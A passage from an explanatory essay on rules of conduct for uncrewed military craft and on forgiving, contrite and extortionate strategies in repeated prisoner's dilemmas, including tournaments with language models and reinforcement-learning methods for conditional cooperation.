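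In a system built on complaints, uncrewed craft have the advantage of recording their encounters. In 2023, for example, the United States published the MQ-9's video of the interception. A delegation at an annual review could examine such a recording instead of choosing between two captains' memories.

### Proposed rules for uncrewed craft

In a 2021 CNAS paper on AI and international stability, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on INCSEA, that would set rules for how autonomous craft behave around other states' forces. One of their reasons was that owners may not fully understand what their systems will do, even when those systems follow fixed rules, because the rules interact in complicated ways. Commanders also can't foresee every situation a craft might face in a contested area.

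Software could also make such an agreement easier to keep. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to land on the island, where China held them for 11 days. One reckless pilot can break a rule that both governments support. Loading the rule into every drone would remove the risk of individual recklessness, but any mistake in the software would also appear in every drone.

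The 2024 CNAS report went into more detail. It recommended agreed radio frequencies so that crewed craft can communicate with uncrewed ones, and a ban on blinding uncrewed craft's navigation sensors or interfering with their control links. It also recommended standard signals, areas where armed uncrewed craft may not go, and a way for an owner to announce that it has lost control of an uncrewed craft.

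CNAS wanted the rules to focus on things the other side can check. Rivals who can't check a rule will suspect each other of breaking it, even when nobody has.

| What a rule might cover | Can the other side check it? |
|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Yes, by radar or other sensors |
| Lights and markings | Yes, by looking |
| Weapons | Sometimes, if they are visible |
| Broadcast identity and location | Yes, by comparison with other sensors |
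| Conduct in routine encounters | Yes, by watching it over time |
| Remote control or autonomy | Not readily |
| Rules of engagement in the software | Not readily |
| The owner's reaction to losing the craft | Not readily |
| Which state owns or controls the craft | Not readily |
| Number of craft in an area | Not readily, since many are small or hard to detect |
| Nuclear weapons on board | Not readily |

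A most needs to know whether B will shoot at 300 metres. A can easily measure B's position, but it can't directly check how B will behave, because that depends on B's software. A could probe B to find out, but rules about distance make this less necessary. If both drones always stay a kilometre apart, what each would do at 300 metres matters much less.

CNAS considered whether uncrewed craft should use lights or markings to show how autonomous they are. Other craft could see a light that means "no human is controlling this drone", but they couldn't check whether that was true. The drone's owner might switch the light on to frighten them away, or leave it off to hide the fact that jamming had worked. Lights that show what the drone is about to do, such as turn or climb, are more useful because other craft can compare them with what it then does.

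The collision regulations already provide a way to announce a loss of control. A vessel that can't manoeuvre as required shows two red lights, one above the other, and other vessels must keep out of its way. A drone could carry the same lights. Shugart also suggests that governments notify each other when a craft has "gone rogue". A notice would help if a software fault sent A toward B's coast, because B's owner would otherwise have to treat the flight as an attack.

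An owner could abuse such a notice by sending a drone across the line on purpose and then saying it was out of control. The other side could not examine the software, but it could track how often the owner reports faults. If 5% of patrols suffer such a fault, the chance of three in a row is about 1 in 8,000, so an owner who reports three in a row either has badly misjudged its equipment or is lying. The agreement could also let the other side shoot down any drone whose owner has declared it out of control. An owner who gave a false notice would then risk losing the drone, and no crew would be harmed.

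Areas closed to armed craft are harder to agree on. Shugart doubts that the United States and China would accept permanent ones, but thinks either military could announce them when tension rises. Compliance is also difficult to check. Observers can see a gun on a drone boat's deck but not explosives packed inside its hull, and a loitering munition, which circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, is itself the weapon.

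CNAS goes against its own advice once, by recommending that neither side put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft even though it lists their presence among the things that are hard to check. It would also make this the only measure that neither side could suspend. The exception is defensible, because even an unverified promise might stop a navy from designing uncrewed craft to carry them, but it relies on trust, which the rest of the proposal tries to do without.

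### What happens to the rules in a crisis

Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine captain, tested these measures in a tabletop exercise that CNAS ran with the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. Breaking Defense reported that the exercise was set six years in the future. In the scenario, China was pressing into waters and airspace it disputed with the Philippines, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier and its escorts to support its ally. Both sides had large numbers of uncrewed aircraft, ships and small submarines.

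The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused or broke them. Shugart argued that this would remove one source of confusion and give away little, because the United States would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. He compared it to driving carefully among reckless drivers, which at least prevents the accidents you would have caused.

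That reasoning works better for some rules than others. Keeping a safe distance and showing lights protect A even if B does neither, but leaving the weapons radar off may make A slower to fire if B attacks. In terms of the earlier games, a rule is safe to adopt alone only if the other side can't gain much by exploiting it. Under the CNAS proposal, the United States would declare that it could suspend the measures at any time, which limits the loss but also makes the declaration less informative.

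The exercise also suggested that one or both sides might set the measures aside in a full crisis. Uncrewed craft would then be useful as what Shugart calls a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A government can show resolve by shooting down a drone, and the other government can accept the loss, though it might not if a crew had died. Rules that protect drones from harassment would remove this milder option.

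Lin-Greenberg's wargames support the same conclusion. But attacking a drone is a smaller escalation than attacking a crewed craft only if both sides see it that way. A government that fires on a drone because it expects a mild response may find that its opponent considered the drone's mission vital. An autonomous drone may also shoot back under rules that its owner loaded when relations were calmer.

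The exercise is weak evidence for either conclusion. Shugart designed the measures, convened the exercise and wrote up its results, and the participants were experts talking through one scenario. There is little other research to compare it with. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by Founders Pledge, describes a CNAS workshop on the same subject that Founders Pledge had helped fund. One participant thought people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems than in all the time before.

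Even if the rules lapse in a crisis, they can still reduce the number of incidents that might start one. Owners should decide in advance what a drone does if the rules lapse while it is out of contact. If A's owner suspends the agreement while A is jammed, A will still act as if B has agreed not to lock its radar on it. A may then treat a lock as an attack, even though the suspension made one predictable.

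### Where the official rules stand

In early 2024, the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, planned to have voluntary guidance for autonomous ships in 2025 and binding rules in 2028, according to CNAS. It later postponed its targets to 2026 for the voluntary code and 2032 for the binding one. As of late 2026, no binding international code for autonomous ships is in force. The binding code in preparation covers cargo ships, so it will not by itself settle how an armed patrol craft should behave.

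Encounters between American and Chinese forces come under a 1998 agreement to consult on maritime safety, the 2014 memorandum, a 2015 supplement on encounters in the air, and CUES. The American proposals would add uncrewed craft to these texts instead of writing new ones. CNAS favours this because both sides have already accepted the rules. It suggests that the United States first make its own declaration alongside allies, then seek small amendments with China, and leave more ambitious measures for later.

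These agreements have a mixed record. Chinese warships have several times come dangerously close to American ones despite the memorandum. CNAS also found that China tends to treat military communication links as a reward for good behaviour, while the United States wants them most when relations are worst. If a government may refuse to answer the telephone after an incident, both sides have to rely more on rules agreed beforehand.

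Some American officers have opposed any special agreement with China. Pedrozo, a retired navy lawyer who advised on American talks with China, argued that INCSEA was partly a substitute for collision regulations that didn't take effect until 1977, and that both countries could now follow those instead. He also thought an INCSEA-style agreement would flatter a Chinese navy that had no global reach. That second point is out of date, since China now has the world's largest navy by number of ships.

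His most useful objection is that an agreement between navies doesn't cover civilian ships that do the harassing for a state. In March 2009 two Chinese cargo ships, directed by Chinese government vessels, tried to snag the cable that the American surveillance ship Impeccable was towing, then stopped in front of it and forced it to make an emergency stop. Uncrewed craft widen this gap. A private company can operate drone boats for a navy, as Saildrone has done for the United States in the Persian Gulf, and the other side may not be able to tell who is in charge. An agreement would have to make each state responsible for any craft working on its behalf.

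SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023) says that navies can be expected to track each other closely more often as they expand, and that it is unclear how well the existing arrangements will cope.

### Why the model may not fit computer networks

Bahney and colleagues argue against applying the rules for ships to programs that meet on computer networks. INCSEA governs the high seas, which belong to nobody, but every server is in some country and has an owner. An intruder is therefore always trespassing, and rules for polite conduct between two intruders would ignore the main complaint of the state whose network they are in.

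They also doubt that network operators can collide in the way ships do. Two hackers in the same system may notice each other and leave without damaging anything. Hackers also don't threaten each other by displaying their weapons, as a ship does when it aims a gun. Revealing a cyberweapon usually shows the target which weakness to repair, so hackers have no equivalent of the mock attack that a rule could ban.

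Their most important objection is political. They see no sign that an agreement about accidents would stop Russia from letting criminal groups run ransomware attacks from its territory. The American and Soviet navies wanted to compete without colliding, but much of the harm on networks is deliberate.

The political objection is strong, but the argument about collisions is weaker for autonomous programs than it was for human hackers. Even a routine scan can crash old industrial controllers, and a program that spreads through a network on its own can reach machines its owner never meant to touch. If two such programs try to disable each other inside a power company's system, they could cause a blackout that neither owner ordered.

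It is still unclear which rules of conduct the owners could check. Unlike a ship, which shows its position and lights, a program can hide its origin or imitate somebody else's program. An owner could make its agents identify themselves, but a hostile owner would not, and a cautious one would worry about helping the defenders. The reporting procedure is easier to copy. The United States and Russia set up emergency communications for cyber incidents under President Obama, and Bahney and colleagues would rather use existing channels than negotiate a new treaty. Through such a channel, an owner whose program had escaped could say which machines it was likely to reach and how to stop it, and the other side could check that against its own systems.

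## Answering provocation when moves can be misread

Rules of conduct don't settle what A should do after B breaks one. Suppose the drones now meet every week at the median line. Each either turns back there, which counts as cooperating, or crosses it, which counts as defecting. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma: 3 each if both turn back, 1 each if both cross, and, if only one crosses, 5 for that drone and 0 for the other. A's owner wants B to lose something by crossing, but doesn't want a crossing caused by a gust of wind to start a cycle of retaliation.

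The usual approach is conditional cooperation, which means cooperating only as long as the other side does. Its simplest form is tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move.

### Axelrod's tournaments

Tit for tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980. He invited people to submit programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself and one that moved at random. Tit for tat won both the first tournament, with 14 entries, and the second, with 63. It can't outscore its opponent in a match, but it scored well with most of the other programs, and programs were ranked by average score.

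The code for the second tournament's entries survives, and Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used it to rerun the tournament 25,000 times in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*. Tit for tat won about 63% of the reruns. The mix of entries suited it because players cooperated on 75% of moves, and many entrants knew the result of the first tournament and had designed programs that would cooperate with tit for tat.

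In the original tournament, every move was carried out as chosen. When Knight and colleagues gave each move a 1% chance of flipping, the cooperation rate fell from 75% to 65%, tit for tat dropped from first place to 28th, and a program that had originally come 47th won. Otto Borufsen's entry, which resembles tit for tat but has extra rules for escaping from alternating retaliation and mutual defection, stayed in the top ten. Knight and colleagues acknowledge that this test is a little unfair, because many entrants would have planned for errors if the rules had included them.

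### How one mistake becomes a feud

Suppose both drones play tit for tat and wind pushes A across the line in week 2.

| Week | A | B | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Turns back | Turns back | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | Crosses by mistake | Turns back | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | Turns back | Crosses | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | Crosses | Turns back | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | Turns back | Crosses | 0 | 5 |

In week 3 B retaliates for week 2, while A copies B's peaceful move from week 2. In week 4 A retaliates for B's retaliation, and the two keep taking turns. Only another mistake can end the pattern. If A turns back by mistake in week 6, when it was due to cross, peace returns. If B crosses by mistake that week instead, both drones cross every week until one makes another mistake.

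In the long run, the four outcomes become equally common, so each owner averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4, or 2.25 a week, compared with 3 if there were no errors. The error rate affects only how soon this happens. If each drone makes the wrong move 1% of the time, the expected payoff is still about 2.58 in week 50 and 2.38 in week 100. An owner who tested the software for a few months might not notice the problem.

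### How much to forgive

Generous tit for tat is the same strategy with some forgiveness. After the other side defects, it cooperates anyway with probability g. More forgiveness ends feuds sooner but makes cheating cheaper, so g has an upper limit. If T is the payoff for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone, the limit is

g = min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}

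The first term is the value of g above which B gains from a single crossing. If B crosses once and then behaves, it gains 5 − 3 = 2 that week. The next week A retaliates with probability 1 − g, and if it does, B loses 3. B therefore breaks even when 3(1 − g) = 2, or g = 1/3. The second term is the value above which B gains from constant crossing. Constant crossing would give B an average of 5g + (1 − g), which exceeds 3 only if g is above 1/2. The smaller limit is 1/3, and *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same value for these payoffs.

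With a 1% error rate, two drones playing generous tit for tat, which forgives one crossing in three, average about 2.97. But the strategy does worse than plain tit for tat against an opponent that never cooperates. Against a drone that crosses every week, it earns about 0.67 a week, while plain tit for tat earns about 1.

When errors are rare, most of the benefit comes from the first few percentage points of forgiveness, so an owner doesn't have to go up to the limit. Forgiving one crossing in ten raises the average between two such drones to about 2.91, and a drone that does this still earns 0.9 against a constant defector.

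The limit also assumes that the drones will keep meeting. If there is only a 90% chance of another encounter after each one, B may escape retaliation, and the limit on forgiveness falls to about 26%. If the chance is below two in three, even tit for tat with no forgiveness can't make a crossing unprofitable.

According to Boyd and Mathew (2021), players that always cooperate can also gradually spread through a group of generous ones, and defectors can then exploit them. Similarly, an owner whose drone had met only peaceful opponents for years might remove the retaliation rule because it seemed useless.

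### Contrition and win-stay, lose-shift

A player can also repair its own mistakes by accepting the punishment. Contrite tit for tat does this by tracking each player's standing. Cooperating puts a player in good standing, and defecting puts it in bad standing unless it was in good standing and the other player was not. The strategy cooperates unless it is in good standing and the other player is in bad standing.

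If A crosses by mistake in week 2, it loses its good standing. In week 3, B crosses in reply and keeps its good standing, while A turns back and regains its own. Both turn back in week 4.

Win-stay, lose-shift (also called Pavlov) repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after a payoff of 0 or 1. After A's mistake in week 2, both drones cross in week 3. Both then switch, so the crossings stop in week 4.

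The second column of this table assumes 1% errors. The last two columns leave out errors and the opening week.

| Strategy | Average against a copy of itself | Average against a constant defector | Constant defector's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 2.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Generous tit for tat (g = 1/3) | 2.97 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
| Contrite tit for tat | 2.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.95 | 0.50 | 3.00 |

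Contrition looks best here, because it ends feuds without giving a constant defector anything. Win-stay, lose-shift looks worst, because it tries to cooperate with a constant defector every second week, and the defector then earns as much as it would from permanent peace.

Nowak and Sigmund (1993) reported that win-stay, lose-shift succeeded unexpectedly in evolutionary simulations, where successful strategies multiply. But Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, concluded from tournaments, simulations and theory that it "is not robust". Both results can hold, because the strategy does well only after most defectors have gone, which A's owner can't assume has happened.

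Wu and Axelrod found that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to noise, while contrition works even better against players that have. This is probably because contrition corrects only a player's own mistakes. Suppose A is contrite and B plays plain tit for tat. If A defects by mistake, it accepts B's retaliation and both return to cooperating. But when the mistake is B's, A retaliates, B copies the retaliation, and they continue to retaliate in turn. A generous A would eventually leave one of B's defections unanswered, which would end the feud no matter who started it. An owner who knows nothing about B's software should therefore probably begin with some generosity.

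### When the two sides disagree about what happened

Contrition requires A to detect its own mistake. In an execution error, a drone makes the wrong move and can detect that it did, as when wind blows A across the line and A's navigation records the crossing. In a perception error, the two sides end up with different beliefs about what happened. If jamming has shifted A's position estimate by 2 km, A may cross the line while recording that it turned back.

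Two contrite drones can't recover from this. B sees an unprovoked crossing and retaliates the next week. A's records show that it did nothing wrong, so it treats B's reply as the first offence and retaliates in turn. The result is the same alternating feud as with plain tit for tat, except that each drone's records now show the other as the aggressor. *Don't Look Back in Anger* describes a similar problem between states, where apologies become impossible because each side believes the other owes one.

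Generosity and win-stay, lose-shift still work here, because neither depends on who was at fault. If each drone misreads 1% of the other's moves, two generous drones average about 2.98, and two that play win-stay, lose-shift average about 2.95. Boerlijst and colleagues describe a variant called Prudent Pavlov, which can recover from both kinds of error.

But these remedies depend on errors being rare. If one in five attempts to turn back fails without the drone noticing, two generous drones average only about 2.4. Boyd and Mathew argue that perception errors are probably common in real relationships, and propose arbitration instead. A player that sees an apparently unjustified defection asks a third party whether the defection happened. Whichever side loses the ruling falls into bad standing and accepts one round of punishment. Arbitration in effect turns a perception error into an execution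 error, since both sides now act on the same account.

In the model, an arbitrator that is right 90% of the time is enough, even when half of all attempts to cooperate fail. Tossing a coin would not work, because a player could then defect without being any more likely to lose the ruling.

A neutral state with a coastal radar could arbitrate disputes at the median line. A jammed drone couldn't receive the ruling in flight, but its owner could load it before the next week's patrol. The main political difficulty is getting an owner to accept a ruling that its own records contradict. The annual reviews under the Incidents at Sea Agreement let the two navies compare accounts, but no third party decided who was right.

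### Extortion

An opponent may also defect on purpose, in a pattern that leaves the other side just enough reason to go on cooperating. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved that a player who remembers only the previous round can force a fixed relationship between the two scores. Suppose B's owner wants B to gain three times as much as A does above the 1 that each would get from mutual defection:

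B's average − 1 = 3 × (A's average − 1)

The following rule achieves this whatever A does:

| What happened last week | Chance that B turns back this week |
|---|---|
| Both turned back | 85% |
| B turned back, A crossed | 50% |
| B crossed, A turned back | 27% |
| Both crossed | 0% |

If A always turns back, it averages 1.91 and B averages 3.73. A can't do better against this rule, so software that only adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score will learn to give in. Press and Dyson point out that only a player that understands its opponent's strategy can improve on this result. It can refuse to cooperate until the terms change, as someone might refuse an insulting share of a prize even if that leaves them with nothing.

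If A plays tit for tat, it automatically refuses to give in to this B's extortion. Both sides drift into crossing every week and score 1 each, which denies B its gain but also leaves A with a much lower score. With generous tit for tat, A does better, averaging 1.54, but B gets 2.62. B would have scored 3 by cooperating, so extortion is the worse choice if B's owner cares only about its own score. A rival that mainly wants to outscore A may still prefer extortion.

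Extortion also works on people. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and the players knew that their opponent was a computer, the extortionate programs outscored the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given. The players may have realised that they couldn't shame or persuade a program, which would make fixed software well suited to extortion.

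*Outlearning extortioners* proposes "unbending" strategies, which resist extortion so that an adapting extortioner does best by becoming fair. For this to work, B's owner must notice that extortion is failing and change the software between patrols, and A's owner must recognise the extortion. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that the definition of extortion requires an exact relationship between the probabilities of cooperating. After 30 weekly patrols with a few navigation errors, B's pattern could look much like that of a nervous or badly built drone.

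### Tournaments with language models

Axelrod's entrants wrote fixed rules, but in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) let language models choose each move in tournaments with scripted strategies such as tit for tat. Each of the seven tournaments had five phases. Strategies that scored well in one phase had more copies in the next, and those that scored badly had fewer. The models made almost 32,000 moves and gave a written reason for each.

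One tournament put three models against a random player and a scripted program that tried to infer its opponent's strategy. Each started with four copies, and every match had a 10% chance of ending after each round.

| Model | Cooperated after being exploited | Cooperated after exploiting the other player | Copies at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63% | 65% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% | 32% | 3 |
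| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 16% | 6 |

With these payoffs and this chance of the game ending, a player can safely forgive up to about 26% of defections. Claude and GPT-4o mini both forgave more than that, but only GPT-4o mini lost copies, so forgiveness alone doesn't explain the ranking. Claude was also quicker to resume cooperation after exploiting another player, which may have cut short some cycles of retaliation.

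A harsher tournament ended matches with a probability of 75% after each round, so most matches lasted only one or two rounds. Retaliation can't protect a cooperative player when there is usually no next round. GPT-4o mini cooperated on 96% of its moves and died out by the third phase, while Gemini cooperated on 2% and finished with 16 of the 24 places.

These models were small even for 2025, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each set of conditions only once. They also never introduced accidental errors into the moves. In one tournament they reintroduced the random player at every phase, and both models forgave more often than in the comparable tournament without it. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 16% to 23% and Gemini's from 3% to 11%. But a random opponent differs from a cooperative one that makes a mistake, so the tournaments measured what players lose by forgiving, not how well forgiveness restores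 cooperation after a mistake. Simulated crises that include accidents come closer to testing that.

A cross-provider study by Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) tested how errors affect strategies that language models write in advance. Four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, each wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies under each of three kinds of prompt, and the same models turned the strategies into code. The strategies played matches of 1,000 rounds, with and without a 10% chance that any move would flip. In a simulated population of 12 agents, the more successful types gradually replaced the others until only one type was left. Coding a complete strategy in advance suits a jammed drone better than having a language model choose each move, since the drone's owner can inspect and test the code before launch.

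Without errors, and with equal numbers of each type at the start, cooperative strategies took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Adding errors made aggressive strategies take over more often in all 12. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt, the share of populations that ended up aggressive rose from 2% to 24%.

The payoffs help explain this. With 10% errors, two tit-for-tat players still fall to an average of 2.25 points a round. Two constant defectors rise from 1 to 1.29 because they sometimes cooperate by accident, so the advantage of being in a cooperative pair falls from 2 points to about 1. Generous players would keep more of that advantage, averaging about 2.74, but strategies written without errors in mind may not be very generous.

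Errors affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least on average. The share of its populations that became cooperative fell by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 15 for GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. An earlier study had found a drop of 13 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Differences between companies are also hard to interpret, because a model that devises good strategies but codes them badly would appear to be a poor strategist.

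### How much the prompt matters

Both studies draw conclusions about how particular models play. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how far such conclusions depend on wording by changing how they presented the same game. Their models played a ten-round game 30 times under each condition, with the same payoffs as the drones. Every prompt described the same strategic player trying to maximise its payoff, but one used a plain paragraph, another a descriptive bullet list and a third a table.

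Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing each other cooperated on 98% of moves with the plain paragraph and on 23% with the bullet list. The table shows, in percentage points, the largest difference in cooperation that each kind of change produced.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the player description | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
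| Framing of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Format of the record of past moves | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

The format of past moves made a statistically significant difference only for GPT-5.2. This is mildly reassuring for conditional cooperation, which depends on reading those moves correctly.

The description's format had a larger effect on GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini when models played each other, but a smaller effect on DeepSeek. Changing from the paragraph to the bullet list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against fixed opponents, but by 75 points against a copy of itself. Retaliation is a likely cause of the larger effect, since a prompt that makes one agent slightly more willing to defect also gives the other agent more defections to answer. A test against scripted opponents could therefore badly underestimate the effect of changing a prompt.

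*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, an earlier version of the work, argued that claims should be no stronger than the checks behind them. By that standard, the model rankings are weak evidence. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's comparable 10% tournament, GPT-4o mini cooperated on 88% of moves and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 85%, a gap that a different layout could easily reverse. Even the 54-point gap between Claude's forgiveness and Gemini's is smaller than the largest formatting effects, although the audits used mostly newer models and didn't measure forgiveness separately. The 94-point gap in the harshest tournament is harder to dismiss.

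The finding that errors favour aggression is better supported, because it appeared with all four models and all three kinds of prompt, and because it is what we would expect from the payoffs. Zúñiga Bolívar's rankings changed much more with the prompt. Without errors, for example, GPT-5.4 Mini's populations became cooperative in 45% to 70% of runs, depending on the prompt.

An owner who lets a language model decide when to retaliate should test it with the exact prompt it will use, against other models as well as scripts, and with some moves deliberately flipped. It may be simpler to have ordinary code make that decision instead. An owner who then sets forgiveness at 10% will get 10%, even if someone later reformats the prompt. The owner can choose the number by hand or use reinforcement learning to find a more elaborate rule.

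## Training conditional cooperation with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program tries different moves and gradually makes the ones that earn more reward more likely. A's owner could run A against a simulated B for millions of patrols and keep the rule that scores best. But if each drone learns only from its own score, both usually learn to cross the median line.

### Why self-interested learners defect

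Suppose A turns back with probability x, B turns back with probability y, and neither remembers earlier weeks. With the payoffs used so far, A's average score is

V = 1 + 4y − x − xy

If A turns back slightly more often, its score falls at a rate of 1 + y, whatever B does. Learning therefore lowers x, and B's learning lowers y for the same reason, until both drones always cross. A would gain a lot if y rose, but its software treats B as a fixed part of the environment, so it never learns to influence y.

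Memory makes retaliation possible, but a learner of this kind still gets no credit for the effect of its retaliation on B's later behaviour. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of these "naive" learners on a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could remember the previous round. Each learner scored −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. After training, the pairs averaged −1.98.

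Crossing a line also takes thousands of small steering decisions, none of which is a defection by itself. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied games like this in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. In these games, an agent cooperates or defects through its whole policy, the rule it uses to choose a move in every situation. In their Gathering game, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove an agent for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

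After 40 million steps of training, the agents fired often when apples grew back slowly and much less when they grew back fast. They also fired more when a hit removed the rival for longer. Leibo and colleagues played the aggressive policies against the peaceful ones and tabulated the scores. Most of the social dilemmas they found were prisoner's dilemmas.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were more aggressive. Firing takes time now and brings apples later, so a patient agent has more reason to fire unless it has also learned to expect retaliation. That condition makes the finding compatible with the earlier result that a higher chance of meeting again supports restraint.

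Larger neural networks also made agents more aggressive in Gathering, because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earned more by catching prey together, and larger networks made them more cooperative because coordinating was the harder skill. The disputed line is probably closer to Gathering, since turning back is easier than shooting down a drone. But all these networks were tiny by current standards.

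### Punishing just long enough

In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) build retaliation into the agent instead of relying on it to learn to retaliate. They first train two policies by self-play. Each copy of the agent receives only its own reward when training the defecting policy, and the sum of both copies' rewards when training the cooperative one.

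During the real game, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. When the other player makes a move that this policy would not have made in the same position, the agent simulates the game many times from that point. Half the simulations begin with the move the other player made and half with the cooperative move, and everyone cooperates afterwards in both halves. The difference in the other player's average reward between the two halves is an estimate of what it gained by deviating.

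The agent keeps a running total of these gains. Once the total passes a threshold, it switches to the defecting policy for k turns, then goes back to cooperating. It chooses k so that the punishment reduces the other player's payoff by more than α times the total gain, where α is greater than 1.

B gains 2 from a single crossing of the median line and loses 2 for each week in which both sides cross. If α is 1.5, the punishment must reduce B's payoff by more than 3, so A crosses for two weeks. If B crosses every week despite the punishment, its weekly payoffs repeat as 5, 1 and 1, averaging 2.33, while A averages 0.67. Raising α to 3 lengthens the punishment to four weeks and cuts B's average to 1.8, but it also doubles both sides' losses from a false alarm.

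Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in Coins, a game on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The middle column below shows how much worse each strategy did against a defector than another defector would have done. The last column shows how much a partner gained by cooperating with the strategy instead of defecting.

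| Strategy | Score against a copy | Extra loss against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Measured punishment | 63 | 16 | 33 |
| Permanent punishment | 2 | 0 | −59 |

Agents that punished permanently did as badly as agents that always defected, because they treated any unexpected move as a betrayal, even a harmless change of route. An agent that uses measured punishment ignores a deviation that gains the other player nothing, so B could turn back a kilometre early or take a different way home without provoking A.

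They also fixed one player's strategy and trained a new, selfish learner against it. The learner came to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but it learned to cooperate with the one that used measured punishment.

The method depends on knowing what the other side wants. If crossing is really worth 7 to B's owner, B gains 4 from it, and a two-week punishment only cancels that gain. In the weekly game, two copies could also fall into a feud, as two tit-for-tat drones do. The threshold is meant to absorb small errors, and feuds were probably uncommon in Coins, given the score of 63.

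### Judging by results alone

A jammed drone may not see what B does, but its owner can still see how the patrols turn out. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) proposed a variant that uses only the agent's own rewards. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and defects while the average is below it. The threshold lies between the reward the agent would get if both sides cooperated and the reward it would get if the other side exploited it.

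If a peaceful week is worth 3 to A and an exploited week 0, A's owner might set the threshold for A's average at 2.7. After 20 peaceful weeks, B would have to cross three times to bring the average below that, and after 200 peaceful weeks, 23 times. A long peace therefore lets B exploit A more often before A punishes it, unless the owner counts only recent weeks. B can end a punishment sooner by giving A something extra, which Peysakhovich and Lerer compare to apologising with flowers.

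The agent that watched its rewards and the agent that judged moves did about equally well in a version of the video game Pong where the player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2. In a riskier version, the other player lost 20 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The average harm was the same, but the reward-watching agent now lost 12.2 points to defectors, while the agent that judged moves lost 3.1. Losing a drone is also a rare, large harm, so an owner who responds only after losses will often respond too late.

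### Shaping how the other side learns

In both methods, people decide in advance that the agent will retaliate. Opponent shaping tries to make retaliation emerge from learning, by choosing behaviour for its effect on how the other agent learns. Foerster and colleagues called their version LOLA. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is about to take one naive learning step, and it maximises the reward it will get after that step. Its update is

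θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

- θ₁ and θ₂ are the adjustable numbers that define A's and B's policies.
- V₁ and V₂ are the total rewards that A and B can expect from those policies, with later rewards counting for less.
- ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change as θ₁ and θ₂ vary.
- δ is the size of A's learning step, and η is the size of the step A expects B to take.
- ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row so that the two factors can be multiplied.

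The first term after θ₁ is ordinary learning. In the second term, ∇₂V₁ measures how much A benefits from a change in B's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much a change in A's policy alters the direction in which B learns.

To see why this produces reciprocity, let p be the probability that A turns back after B turned back the week before, and q the probability that A turns back after B crossed. B ignores the past and turns back with probability y. Suppose all three start at 50% and η is 0.1. These are the pressures on A's two numbers, leaving out δ, discounting and the opening week:

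| | Ordinary learning | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| p (after B turned back) | −0.75 | +1.05 | +0.30 |
| q (after B crossed) | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

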